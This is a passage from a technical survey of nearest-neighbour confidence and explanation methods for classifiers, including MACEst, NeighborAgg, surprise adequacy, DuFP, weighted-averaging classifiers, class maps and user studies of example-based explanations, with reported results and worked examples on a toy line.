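The features may also be unsuited to the purpose. Mandelbaum and Weinshall (2017) tried a similar score a year earlier in *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers*. They weight each of an input's $k$ nearest training points by $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is its distance from the input in feature space. The score is the share of the total weight that belongs to points with the predicted label. They compared ordinarily trained networks with networks trained in two other ways. One adds a penalty for placing images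 of the same class far apart or images of different classes close together. The other, adversarial training, includes images altered to mislead the network.

| Training | CIFAR-100: confidence | CIFAR-100: neighbour share | STL-10: confidence | STL-10: neighbour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.8% | 78.9% | 80.4% | 79.8% |
| With distance penalty | 83.4% | 85.3% | 77.5% | 82.4% |
| Adversarial | 84.4% | 84.3% | 81.2% | 86.3% |

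*AUROC for finding errors. STL-10 is a set of photographs in ten classes.*

On these two data sets, the predicted class's share of nearby training points was less informative than confidence with features from ordinary training, but about as informative or more so with features from the other two kinds of training. On SVHN, this share was slightly more informative than confidence with all three kinds. It is therefore a useful signal in some networks and not in others, so a negative result with one set of features may not hold for others.

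The neighbour share is worse than the trust score at detecting inputs far from the training data. On the line, with all four training points as neighbours, the input at 20 scores 98%, higher than the 96% for the ordinary input at 0.8. The input at 2,000 also scores 98%, because moving outward multiplies every weight by the same factor.

### Adding distance and the classifier's output

Green and colleagues designed their own method, MACEst, to give a low probability of being right to inputs unlike the training data. They set aside some labelled examples that the classifier has not trained on. For a new input, they find the $k$ nearest of these examples in each class $c$ and compute

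$$\sigma_c = a E_c + b \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{d_i}{i},$$

where $E_c$ measures how often the classifier is wrong on those neighbours, with nearer ones counting more, and $d_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th nearest. They divide each $\sigma_c$ by the average over all classes and apply a softmax to the negative values, which gives every class a probability. They use a further set of labelled examples to choose the $a$ and $b$ that make these probabilities best calibrated.

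On the noise images, MACEst gave probabilities near 10%, the value for a guess among ten digits, and almost no high ones. Green and colleagues also added more and more noise to test data until the classifier's accuracy fell to about 10%. The average confidence from four standard recalibration methods levelled off at around 50%, while MACEst's fell along with the accuracy.

The results on ordinary test data were mixed. The average gap between stated probability and accuracy was 0.5% on MNIST, compared with 0.7% for the best of the four recalibration methods. The gap was 4.5% on a set of census records, compared with 2.2% for the best of the four. Green and colleagues conclude that the standard methods will often be good enough where new data resemble the training data.

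Absolute distance enters the formula, but dividing by the average over classes removes much of its effect. Far from all the data, the distance term dominates and is nearly the same for every class, so all the classes get about the same probability. This corresponds to the trust score's limit of 1, but on a better scale. At moderate distances, the trust score's old problem remains. With one neighbour per class and no errors among the neighbours, MACEst's formula gives the prediction B a probability of 76% at 6.5, but gives the correct prediction A only 66% at 2. The two methods also produced similar rankings in practice, with a rank correlation of 0.96 on MNIST test images, where 1 means an identical order. MACEst's main advantage there is that users can read its score as a probability.

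*Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2022) combines distances with the classifier's output. Its method, NeighborAgg, finds the $K$ nearest training points in every class and turns each distance $d$ into a similarity, $e^{-d}$. A small neural network takes these similarities and the classifier's probability for every class as inputs. It learns how to weight each input from a labelled validation set, and its output for the predicted class is the NeighborAgg score. Xiong and colleagues compared how well this score, confidence and the trust score find errors.

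| Data | Classifier | Confidence | Trust score | NeighborAgg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter recognition | Logistic regression | 85.3% | 95.8% | 99.1% |
| Letter recognition | Random forest | 93.9% | 91.0% | 96.5% |
| Letter recognition | Neural network | 90.7% | 88.5% | 95.0% |
| Landsat | Logistic regression | 88.1% | 91.6% | 93.4% |
| Landsat | Random forest | 90.3% | 88.5% | 91.2% |
| Landsat | Neural network | 84.4% | 88.1% | 91.8% |
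| Card default | Logistic regression | 65.2% | 61.6% | 67.6% |
| Card default | Random forest | 68.9% | 59.7% | 69.3% |
| Card default | Neural network | 69.0% | 60.2% | 69.7% |
| MNIST | Image network | 90.5% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Image network | 91.3% | 91.3% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Image network | 83.7% | 87.0% | 87.5% |

*AUROC for finding errors. The first nine rows use tabular data.*

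The trust score beat confidence in only three of the nine tabular comparisons, but it was ahead on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and level on Fashion-MNIST. This is almost the reverse of what Jiang and colleagues found. The classifiers' accuracy may explain part of the difference. Logistic regression can draw only straight boundaries, so nearby labels can reveal many errors that its own confidence misses. A random forest already groups an input with similar training examples, so a neighbour search adds less. The CIFAR-10 network also seems to have been only about 80% accurate, judging by the precision of a detector that ranked its errors barely better than chance. Jiang and colleagues' network was 93.6% accurate.

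The trust score did worst on card default, where the task is to predict which credit-card customers will fail to pay. Two customers with nearly the same records may well have different outcomes. The nearest defaulter and the nearest non-defaulter are then about equally close, and which one is closer is largely luck. Even the ideal classifier would make many errors on such data, and the theorem does not cover that case.

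Xiong and colleagues compared the trust score with their own method, which had the advantage of training on extra labelled data. Their description of the trust score also does not mention the filter, without which the score is more vulnerable to mislabelled points. The results are still good evidence that the trust score cannot generally replace confidence. When Xiong and colleagues gave their network only the similarities or only the classifier's probabilities, it did worse than with both on all seven tabular data sets in that test, so each source contained information about errors that the other lacked.

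NeighborAgg's similarities do preserve absolute distance. For the input at 20, the similarity to the nearest B is about 0.0000003. But once all the similarities are close to zero, NeighborAgg's score depends only on the classifier's probabilities. If the classifier is overconfident far from the training data, the score could therefore be too high as well. The validation set contains only ordinary inputs, so NeighborAgg has little chance to learn that predictions with near-zero similarities are less reliable.

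An alternative is to keep two scores, one for errors and one for OOD inputs. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, evaluated both tasks together on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for OOD detection, and report that classifiers with two scores were substantially more reliable than classifiers with one. Their result is about pairs of scores in general, not the trust score, but the example on the line illustrates how a pair could work. A rule that rejects any input with a trust score below 1 or a training-set distance above 1.2 accepts the correct predictions at 0.8, 2 and 4.3. It rejects the error at 3.5 because of its trust score, and the inputs at 6.5 and 20 because of their distance.

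## Surprise adequacy: choosing test inputs by distance from the predicted class

A neural network in use may receive far more inputs than people can label. Testers looking for its mistakes must therefore choose which inputs to label first, and the most useful are those it is likely to get wrong. For ordinary programs, testers can check how much of the code their tests execute, but they learn little from this about a neural network, because its behaviour depends on learned weights rather than branches of code. In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) proposed measuring how unusual an input's activations are compared with those of the training data. They noted that an input can be surprising as an example of one class even if it is unsurprising compared with the whole training set, so for classifiers they measure surprise relative to the predicted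 class.

### The distance-based score

Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) starts by finding the nearest training input to which the network gives the same label as the new input. This is the reference point, $x_r$. If $h(x)$ is the vector of activations for input $x$, the score is

$$\mathrm{DSA}(x) = \frac{\|h(x) - h(x_r)\|}{\min_{i:\, \hat y(x_i) \neq \hat y(x)} \|h(x_r) - h(x_i)\|}.$$

The score is the distance from the input to the reference point, divided by the distance from the reference point to the nearest training input with a different predicted label. A score of 1 means the two distances are equal.

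In the earlier example on a line (A at 0 and 1, B at 4 and 5), suppose the network labels all four training points correctly.

| Input | Predicted class | Reference point | Distance to it | Its distance to the nearest rival | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | A | 1 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.07 |
| 3.5 | A | 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.83 |
| 20 | B | 5 | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |

The trust score also compares the predicted class with a rival, but measures both distances from the input, so it tends to 1 far from the data. DSA measures the second distance between two training points, so the denominator can never exceed the diameter of the training set. The score therefore grows without limit as the predicted-class distance grows. At 2,000 it is 499. (It can't grow like this in features that a normalisation layer keeps within bounds.)

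DSA also does well on the five inputs from the earlier comparison of tasks. The error at 3.5 scores 0.83 and the OOD input at 6.5 scores 0.38, while the three correct predictions score at most 0.33.

Kim and colleagues also defined surprise coverage, because they wanted testers to use more than just the most surprising inputs. A photograph of a traffic sign would get a high surprise score from an animal classifier, but it would be a poor test of one. To compute surprise coverage, testers divide the range of scores up to a chosen limit into equal buckets and find the share of buckets that contain at least one test input. With eight buckets between 0 and 4, the three inputs in the table cover three buckets, or 37.5%.

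The likelihood-based variant, LSA, uses only the training inputs with the same predicted label as the new input. It centers a Gaussian on each one, averages the Gaussians to estimate the density at the new input, and takes the negative logarithm. With a standard deviation of 1, the three inputs on the line score 1.1, 4.7 and 114. LSA is thus similar to a smoothed distance to the predicted class. The density estimate takes a lot of computation and is prone to numerical problems, so Kim and colleagues computed it on one layer at a time and dropped activations that hardly vary.

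### Where the distance-based score misleads

Dividing by the gap between classes makes DSA scores hard to compare across the feature space. If B had a training point at 1.1, the input at 0.8 would score 2 instead of 0.07, although its distance to class A would still be 0.2. When a class lies far from all the others, an input assigned to it can score low even if it is far from the training data. If B's nearest point were at 101, an input at 51 labelled A would score only 0.5, despite being 50 units from the nearest training point.

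The score also does not reflect direction. Inputs at 3.25 and 6, both labelled B, each score 0.25, although the first lies towards A and the second away from it.

A single wrong label can raise or lower the score if the network has learned it. Adding the point at 3.6 from the earlier examples, wrongly labelled A, gives the input at 3.5 a reference point only 0.1 away and lowers its score from 0.83 to 0.25. Adding a point at 0.9 wrongly labelled B instead raises the score of the ordinary input at 0.8 to 2.

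This happens only if the network has learned the wrong label, because DSA groups training inputs by the network's predictions, not by their labels. If the network classifies the point at 3.6 as B despite its A label, the input at 3.5 scores 0.96, so the labelling error does little harm. But the grouping can also make a wrong prediction look better supported than it is, when the network makes the same mistake on similar training data. If the network wrongly classifies the training point at 4 as A, that point becomes the reference point for 3.5, and the score falls to 0.5.

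### Experiments by the score's inventors

Kim and colleagues first tested whether surprising images are harder to classify. They used a digit network with 99.3% accuracy on MNIST and a photograph network with 82.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell as they included more surprising test images. They showed this in plots but gave no correlation coefficient, so the strength of the relationship is hard to judge.

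They next altered the 10,000 test images of each data set with five kinds of adversarial attack. DSA computed on all neurons separated altered digits from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 97.0% to 99.4%, depending on the attack. For CIFAR-10 the range was 71.7% to 92.8%. AUROC also varied widely between layers. For one attack on the CIFAR-10 network, DSA's ranged from 62% to 90%. For another attack, on the digit network, LSA's was above 99% at three layers but 38% at the last hidden layer, where the altered digits scored as less surprising than the ordinary ones.

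In the third experiment, Kim and colleagues trained the network for five more epochs on 100 altered images, sampled either from the lowest quarter of the range of surprise scores or from wider parts of it. They report that sampling more widely improved accuracy on altered images by up to 77.5%, which is a relative gain, from 15.6% to 27.7% for one attack on the digit network. Sampling from the full range gave the best result in 13 of the 23 combinations of score, network and type of altered image.

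In *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2023) repeated the work with more data sets, including ImageNet. Accuracy again fell as surprise rose. The table shows how well the scores detected altered images, from the hardest attack to the easiest.

| Data set | Network accuracy | DSA | LSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.4% | 96.4–99.0% | 33.6–95.8% |
| SVHN | 92.5% | 81.3–100% | 80.7–100% |
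| CIFAR-10 | 81.9% | 65.6–82.7% | 50.3–99.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.5% | 52.7–85.6% | 53.0–89.7% |

*AUROC for telling altered images from ordinary ones, at one chosen layer per network.*

Both scores were close to chance for the hardest attack on CIFAR-100, where the trust score also failed. The two variants can also rank inputs differently: their rank correlation was only 0.10 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.75 or higher on the other three data sets. On CIFAR-10, LSA correlated much more strongly (0.85) with a third variant, which uses the Mahalanobis distance to the predicted class. DSA may differ because it is the only one of the three that divides by the gap to a rival class.

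The retraining results were weaker than in 2018. Sampling from the full range was best in 39 of 66 combinations, but the gains were generally small. In the case behind the 77.5% figure, accuracy rose this time from 24.6% to 28.9%, a relative gain of 17%. Kim and colleagues now advise against relying on surprise alone to choose retraining data. They explain that a high score suggests the training set contained nothing similar, but that other inputs may still improve the network more.

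### Randomness and computing time

Networks with the same design and training data still differ, because training starts from random weights. To see how much this affects surprise adequacy, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella trained the same digit network 100 times in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (2021). They measured how well each score detected adversarial digits and digits with more realistic corruptions, such as changed contrast.

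DSA's average AUROC was 97.1% on adversarial digits and 83.5% on corrupted ones. LSA averaged 92.4% and 77.9%, and varied more. Depending only on the training run, LSA's AUROC ranged from 88.2% to 96.3% on adversarial digits and from 75.8% to 79.5% on corrupted ones, where DSA ranged from 82.8% to 84.2%. The warning about randomness therefore applies mainly to LSA. Someone comparing methods on a single network could easily mistake a lucky run for a better method, and Weiss and colleagues recommend averaging LSA over several trained networks.

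They also made DSA much faster. The original program compared each new input with the training data in a loop and took 2 minutes 12 seconds to score 10,000 digits on a desktop computer. Their version gives the same scores in 4 seconds. Using a random third of the training data lowered the AUROC on adversarial digits by less than one percentage point. In the 2023 study, a tenth of the training data gave nearly the same DSA ranking on SVHN (a rank correlation of 0.92) but a less similar one on CIFAR-10 (0.80).

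Weiss and colleagues also tried to guard against noisy training points by keeping only the least surprising points in each class, much as the trust score's filter keeps only points in the densest regions. This did no better than keeping a random sample. But the experiment used MNIST, which has few labelling errors, so it is weak evidence about data with many.

### Comparison with plain confidence

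Adversarial images are a doubtful test of whether surprise helps find ordinary mistakes. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, point out that such images also make errors easier to detect with confidence scores. An attack typically makes the smallest change that alters the prediction, so the original class keeps a high softmax probability and the new prediction has low confidence. Weiss and Tonella therefore used ordinary test inputs and realistically corrupted ones, and trained 100 networks on each of four data sets.

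They scored each ranking by its average percentage of faults detected (APFD), a standard measure in software testing. If a tester works through $N$ inputs in the given order, and the $M$ errors turn up at positions $t_1, \dots, t_M$, then

$$\mathrm{APFD} = 1 - \frac{t_1 + \dots + t_M}{NM} + \frac{1}{2N}.$$

A random order scores 50% on average. A perfect order scores less than 100%, because even then the errors can't all come first. For a network that is wrong on 30% of inputs, the best possible score is 85%. The formula implies a simple relation to the AUROC for misclassification detection:

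$$\mathrm{AUROC} - 50\% = \frac{\mathrm{APFD} - 50\%}{\text{accuracy}}.$$

The last two columns of the table use this relation and are approximate.

| Ordinary test inputs | APFD: softmax confidence | APFD: DSA | AUROC: softmax confidence | AUROC: DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.2% | 92.5% | 99% | 93% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.4% | 76.7% | 90% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.8% | 61.2% | 80% | 66% |
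| Film reviews (IMDb) | 73.5% | 66.2% | 78% | 69% |

Softmax confidence was clearly better than the surprise scores at finding errors on all four data sets. It ranked the digits in about one second, while DSA took nearly 18 minutes. DSA was the best of the surprise scores, and LSA did no better than a random order on CIFAR-10. When the researchers added corrupted inputs, confidence stayed ahead, but by less than a percentage point on Fashion-MNIST (72.3% against 71.5%).

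Weiss and Tonella mainly set out to re-examine DeepGini, which scores an input by one minus the sum of its squared softmax probabilities. DeepGini beat the surprise scores, as its inventors had reported, but was not significantly better than plain softmax confidence.

DSA did better at choosing retraining data. On corrupted Fashion-MNIST, retraining on inputs chosen by DSA or by softmax confidence gave accuracy 1.4 percentage points higher than retraining on randomly chosen inputs. Across all the retraining experiments, DSA and the simple confidence scores did not differ significantly. The gains were small for every method, and much of the variation came from randomness in training.

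DSA may be weak at finding errors partly because it uses no information about the true labels beyond what the network has already learned. Its features and class groupings both come from the network. The trust score can use the same features, but it also uses the labels from the training set.

### Combining ambiguity and distance

Surprise adequacy is still a common baseline in software testing. *MetaSel* (2025) compares its method for networks adapted from an existing model with all three variants. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) studies 15 measures, including DSA and LSA, when the test data differ from the training data. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the comparison to language models for code.

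In *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (September 2026), Li, Chen and colleagues reported that distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) had an APFD between 49% and 51% in every setting they tried, which is no better than chance. However, they ordered inputs by surprise coverage and not by the scores themselves. Coverage is increased by filling every bucket of surprise scores, which means unsurprising inputs are chosen as readily as surprising ones. Weiss and Tonella had found that DSA reached 92.5% on MNIST with the raw scores but only about 65% with coverage. The 2026 figures are therefore evidence against using surprise coverage to find errors, but little evidence about DSA itself.

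Li and colleagues' own method, DuFP, estimates the density of each class from $r_c$, the distance to the input's k-th nearest training point in class $c$. In a feature space of $d$ dimensions, the density is proportional to $1/r_c^{\,d}$. If all classes are the same size, the method's two component scores become

$$s_{\text{ambiguity}} = \left(\frac{r_{\text{predicted}}}{r_{\text{rival}}}\right)^{d}, \qquad s_{\text{atypicality}} \propto r_{\text{predicted}}^{\,d}.$$

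The first ranks inputs in the same order as an inverted trust score without the filter, and the second ranks them in the same order as the predicted-class distance. DuFP takes the logarithm of each, rescales both to between 0 and 1 over the test set, and adds them with adjustable weights. Unlike DSA, it groups the training points by their true labels.

Li and colleagues tested DuFP on six image and text data sets, each in an ordinary, a corrupted and a partly adversarial version. It ranked first in 14 of the 18 settings and second in the other four. On ordinary inputs, its APFD was higher than that of softmax confidence by 0.5 percentage points (on a 100-class subset of ImageNet) to 4.9 points (on a set of Wikipedia texts). The largest gain, from 50.3% to 65.8%, was on the partly adversarial version of the house-number data set. Distances to labelled training points can be better than confidence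 for finding errors, at least when a method combines the predicted-class distance with a comparison between classes.

Unlike DSA, DuFP cannot grow without limit. It scales every feature vector to length one before measuring distance, so two inputs can be at most 2 apart. This scaling also discards the vectors' original lengths, which DkNN's cosine similarity ignores too.

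## Showing people the training examples behind a prediction

The scores in the earlier sections reduce the nearby training examples to a number, which developers use to trigger a warning or choose which inputs people label first. Developers can also explain a prediction by showing people the examples, or something computed from them. The explanation is useful if it helps people tell right predictions from wrong ones.

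### Which words the neighbours depend on

A simple way to explain a text classifier's prediction is to remove one word at a time and see how far the confidence falls. In *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) argued that a network's confidence is too unreliable for this purpose. They replaced it with the share of neighbours that agree with the prediction, counting neighbours at every layer as DkNN does. If $s(x)$ is that share for a text $x$, and $x_{-i}$ is the text without its $i$-th word, the importance of the word is

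$$s(x) - s(x_{-i}).$$

One of their networks has five layers, and they take 75 neighbours at each, so $s$ is a share of 375 neighbours. One of their examples is the positive film-review sentence "Schweiger is talented and terribly charismatic". Suppose 360 of its neighbours (96%) are positive. The program deletes "talented", runs the shortened sentence through the network and searches for neighbours again. If only 255 are now positive, the share is 68%, so "talented" has an importance of 28 percentage points. If deleting "terribly" leaves the count at 360, its importance is zero. These counts are invented, but "terribly" also had no importance in the published result. When importance was measured by confidence instead, "terribly" counted against the positive prediction, as if it had its usual negative meaning.

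To see whether this was a general pattern, Wallace and colleagues took positive reviews containing "great", replaced it with a word such as "wonderful", and put "terribly" in front. This gave 66 texts. They ranked the words in each text from most negative to most positive. They also counted how many words each method highlighted in ordinary test sentences, which average 20 words. The gradient method in the table uses the slope of the network's output to estimate the effect of removing a word.

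| Importance measured by | Words highlighted per sentence | Average rank of "terribly" (1 = most negative) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| Drop in confidence | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| Drop in neighbour agreement | 3.7 | 7.9 |

An average rank of 7.9 shows only that the neighbour method did not treat "terribly" as strongly negative, not that it recognised the word's positive meaning. In a 20-word sentence, a random order would give an average rank of 10.5. A method that rarely gives any word much importance would also avoid treating "terribly" as strongly negative. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. If a review expresses the same opinion in four ways, removing any one word leaves the neighbours in agreement, so the method may highlight nothing.

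Wallace and colleagues also applied the method to SNLI, a data set in which a classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. Earlier researchers had found words in SNLI that give away the answer, such as "sleeping", which is common in contradictions. The neighbour method ranked 14 of 15 such words higher than the confidence method did, and both always ranked "nobody" first. In one case the network wrongly decided that a man in a blue shirt "is wearing a black shirt", and the neighbour method gave most of the importance to "wearing" instead of the colour, which is a useful clue for a developer who suspects that the network relies on shortcuts.

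Replacing the softmax with the neighbours' vote changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points on the six text tasks, but the two classifiers can still reach their answers differently. If removing an irrelevant word lowers the network's confidence, highlighting that word correctly describes the network, even though the explanation looks poor to a person. Wallace and colleagues judged the explanations mainly by whether they matched human intuition and did not test them on users.

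### Predicting by a weighted sum of examples

The gap between the prediction and its explanation largely disappears if the classifier computes its answer from the training examples in the first place. In *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, Card, Zhang and Smith (2019) removed the softmax from a neural network and used the distances between feature vectors instead. If $h$ is the vector for the new input and $h_i$ the vector for training example $i$, the probability of class $c$ is

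$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, y_i = c} e^{-\|h - h_i\|^2}}{\sum_i e^{-\|h - h_i\|^2}}.$$

Each training example adds weight to its own label, and that weight falls quickly with distance. Mandelbaum and Weinshall's neighbour share has a similar form, but they computed it for networks with an ordinary softmax. Card and colleagues trained the network with the weighted sum itself, computed over the other examples in each training batch. Each training pass through the data took about 50% longer.

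If the position is the feature vector in the earlier example on a line (A at 0 and 1, B at 4 and 5), then for the input at 0.8, the A point at 1 has a weight of 0.96 and the A point at 0 has a weight of 0.53. The two B points together have a weight of less than 0.0001. The probability of A is therefore above 99.99%. The point at 1 contributes about 65 percentage points of this, and the point at 0 contributes about 35.

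Nobody can read the whole sum when there are thousands of training examples, so Card and colleagues checked how often the few nearest examples alone gave the same label as all the examples together. The table covers six of their nine data sets.

| Data set | Accuracy with softmax | Accuracy with weighted sum | Same label from nearest example | Same label from ten nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income (census) | 85.1% | 85.0% | 85% | 93% |
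| Covertype (forest types) | 77.4% | 76.0% | 76% | 77% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.8% | 92.7% | 95% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 89.7% | 96% | 98% |
| Stack Overflow questions | 86.9% | 86.6% | 81% | 85% |
| Amazon reviews | 74.0% | 73.8% | 78% | 90% |

Using the weighted sum lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on Covertype and by at most 0.3 on the other eight data sets. For images, a short list of examples usually summarised the full sum accurately. On Covertype, however, the ten nearest examples supported a different label from the full sum in almost a quarter of cases, so a user who saw only those ten would often misunderstand how the classifier reached its answer.

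The weights also show when an example has little support. One Fashion-MNIST test image showed wide-legged trousers, which are rare in that data set. The classifier labelled it correctly and the nearest training images looked similar, but their weights were low. Card and colleagues take this as a reason to be sceptical of the prediction.

The probabilities do not reveal such cases because, like other scores that must add up to one, they do not preserve absolute distance. On the line, the input at 20 has a probability of almost 100% for B, although the total weight is about $10^{-98}$. Card and colleagues therefore compute credibility from each class's weight before it is divided by the total, using the same calibration procedure as DkNN. Credibility then depends on how close the input is to training examples of the predicted class.

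Card and colleagues tested this on Covertype by leaving one forest type out of training. Ordinary inputs have an average credibility of about 50%. With a softmax network and credibility based on its probabilities, the unseen forest type averaged 90%, so it looked more typical than ordinary inputs. With the weighted-sum network and undivided weights, it averaged 20%. The change of score probably matters more than the change of network, since they note that their networks also tend to give high probabilities to unfamiliar inputs.

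### Similar examples and influential examples

People who see a training example beside a prediction may assume that the example caused the prediction. Distance alone cannot show whether it did, so testing that assumption would require removing the example, retraining the classifier and checking whether the output changes.

The training example nearest to an input can have no influence on the prediction. For example, a support vector machine trained on points on the line has its boundary at 2.5, midway between the closest points of the two classes, 1 and 4. The nearest training example to an input at 0.2 is 0, but removing it would not move the boundary. Removing the example at 4, which is much farther from the input, would move the boundary to 3, because the next example of that class is at 5.

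Wallace and colleagues call the training examples closest to an input "influential according to the model". That is accurate for a classifier that predicts by a vote among those examples. An ordinary softmax network does not look up training examples when it predicts, and Card and colleagues describe the nearest neighbours as only an approximate explanation of its predictions.

Even in the weighted-sum classifier, the weights show exactly how much each example contributed to the sum, but not why the network placed the input near those examples. The network learned its features from all the training data, so an example with almost no weight in the sum may have affected where the network places the input and the other examples. Retraining without a highly weighted example could also move the remaining examples and change the prediction by more or less than its weight suggests.

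Similar examples may also be hard to understand. Wallace and colleagues found no interpretable neighbours in their film-review and SNLI experiments, although Papernot and McDaniel had found them for images.

### A map of each class

Developers who already have labels may want to look at a whole class instead of one prediction. Raymaekers, Rousseeuw and Hubert (2020) introduced the class map for this purpose in *Visualizing classification results*. It plots every example with a given label, so that a developer can look for mislabelled examples, overlaps between classes and unusual subgroups.

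The revised version of the paper, *Class maps for visualizing classification results* (2020), defines the vertical axis as the probability of the alternative class (PAC). Let $p_g$ be the classifier's probability for the example's given label $g$, and $\tilde p$ the highest probability of any other class. Then

$$\mathrm{PAC} = \frac{\tilde p}{p_g + \tilde p}.$$

The PAC is below 0.5 when the classifier assigns the given label a higher probability than any other class, and above 0.5 when it assigns another class a higher probability. If the given label has a probability of 30% and the most probable alternative has 60%, the PAC is 0.67.

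The horizontal axis is farness, which measures how unusual the example's distance from its given class is:

$$\mathrm{farness}(i, g) = P\big(D(X, g) \leq D(x_i, g)\big),$$

where $D$ is distance to the class and $X$ is a random member of it. A farness of 0.9 means that about 90% of the class lies at least as close as the example does. The distance depends on the classifier. For a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, it is the median distance to the k nearest examples of the class, rescaled to make classes comparable. For a classifier that models each class as a roughly elliptical cloud, it is the Mahalanobis distance.

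The map also computes each example's farness from every class. If the smallest value exceeds a cutoff, typically 0.99, the map draws a black border around the point. Because this check uses the minimum over all classes, it does not depend on the example's own label or on the prediction.

The paper illustrates the map with data from a pear orchard, where the aim is to tell flower buds from branches, bud scales and the trees' supports. The map for "bud" shows 363 examples, and the paper discusses five of them.

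| Point | PAC | Farness from "bud" | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Near 0 | Ordinary | A typical bud |
| b | High | Ordinary | Classified as a scale, probably where buds and scales overlap |
| c | About 0.5 | Ordinary | A borderline case between two classes |
| d | High | Large | Classified as a support and far from the buds, so the label deserves a check |
| e | Low | Large | Classified as a bud but far from every class, so it has a black border |

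Point e shows why the map needs two axes. The classifier strongly prefers "bud" for it, yet no class fits it well.

On handwritten digits, the map for the digit 1 revealed a subgroup of 1s with a horizontal stroke at the bottom. The classifier disagreed with the label for 306 of the 6,742 images labelled 1, and classified 104 of those as 2s. Most of the 104 belonged to this subgroup. They were correctly labelled, but the classifier had not learned to recognise the style, so removing them as errors would have been a mistake.

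Unlike predicted-class distance, the class map uses the given label. The classifier labels the input at 3.5 on the line A, although its true class is B. On a map of class B, this input would have a PAC above 0.5, and a low farness because it lies close to the other Bs. It would therefore appear on the map as an ordinary B that the classifier got wrong, whereas judged by predicted-class distance it is a poorly supported A.

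This also limits the map to labeled data. For a new input, the predicted label could be used in place of the true one, but the PAC would then never exceed 0.5, since the predicted class always has the highest probability. The upper half of the map, where disagreements appear, would be empty.

### Do the examples help people catch errors?

Showing people a prediction's nearest training examples can make wrong predictions seem more reasonable. Two experiments in *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), with 349 participants in total, used real errors by a digit classifier and explained them with the three nearest training images. All the errors were near misses. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) reports that in a similar test by Kenny and colleagues, people who saw the neighbours judged the errors to be "less incorrect" than people who did not, while their opinion of correct classifications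 stayed the same. Since participants could read the digits for themselves, the neighbours may have helped them understand why the classifier made the mistake, which is different from helping them detect it.

Judging a prediction is harder when people do not know the classes. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *PCNN* that most earlier studies showed users only examples of the predicted class. Several of those studies found that seeing neighbours improved people's decisions. But Taesiri and colleagues found that users judging predictions of bird species accepted 81.5% of the wrong ones. If a classifier mistakes another tern for a Caspian tern, the nearest Caspian terns in the training set are likely to look much like the bird in the photograph.

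Nguyen and colleagues instead showed the nearest image from each of the five most probable classes. They recruited 60 lay users at their institution and gave each 30 bird photographs, drawn from 300 that the classifier got right and 300 that it got wrong. For each photograph, users saw the predicted species and five training images, then accepted or rejected the prediction.

| | Five images of the predicted class | One image from each of five classes |
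|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 27 |
| Correct predictions accepted | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 22.3% | 49.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 54.6% | 64.6% |

Five images of the predicted class let the user judge only how close the input is to that class, as the predicted-class distance does. Images from rival classes let the user compare how close the input is to each class, as the trust score does. Showing rival classes more than doubled the share of errors that users caught, though they still missed about half. It also made them reject about twice as many correct predictions.

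Which display is better depends on how often the classifier is wrong. About half the predictions in the study were wrong, but the classifier was right on 88.6% of the full test set. If users behaved the same way at that rate, their accuracy would be about 83% with images of the predicted class and 76% with images from five classes, compared with 89% if they accepted every prediction. Images from five classes lead to higher accuracy than images of the predicted class only if the classifier is wrong more than 29% of the time. At the test set's error rate, they are the better choice only if missing an error is more than about three times as bad as rejecting a correct prediction. People might well become less suspicious if errors were rare, so these figures are only a rough guide.

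The study had no group that saw the prediction without examples. It therefore shows that images from several classes help people find errors better than images from one class do, but not that either display is better than showing no examples.

The choice of features may be part of the difficulty. Nguyen and colleagues also tried to improve the classifier by re-ranking its most probable classes by how similar the nearest image from each class was to the input. Accuracy fell from 85.8% to 60.2% when they measured similarity in the classifier's own features, but rose to 87.7% when they used a separate network they had trained to judge whether two images show the same species. The nearest image of a class can therefore be a poor guide to whether the input belongs to that class, and users in the study had to rely on such images.

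Some newer studies ask people to estimate a number. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from estate agents, who value a house by looking at similar houses with known prices. Such examples are hard to use when they differ from the house in several ways at once, so the researchers change one attribute of the example at a time until it matches the house, and show how the model's estimate changes at each step. Users were more accurate with these adjusted examples than with unadjusted ones. Similar adjustments might help with a classifier's neighbours, which can also differ from the input in many ways, but the study did not test classification.

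In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), ten sonographers estimated the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images, with a model that explains its estimates by comparison with prototypes. Ten participants are better suited to showing how individual clinicians differ than to measuring an average benefit.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses language models in place of human participants. It prompts a model to act as a participant in a user study and gives it a prediction about a census record, along with the two nearest training examples. Each example includes both its true label and the classifier's prediction, which shows whether the classifier was wrong on similar cases. Using language models makes it easier to compare many kinds of explanation, but the results apply to human users only if people respond to the explanations in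 the same way as the models.

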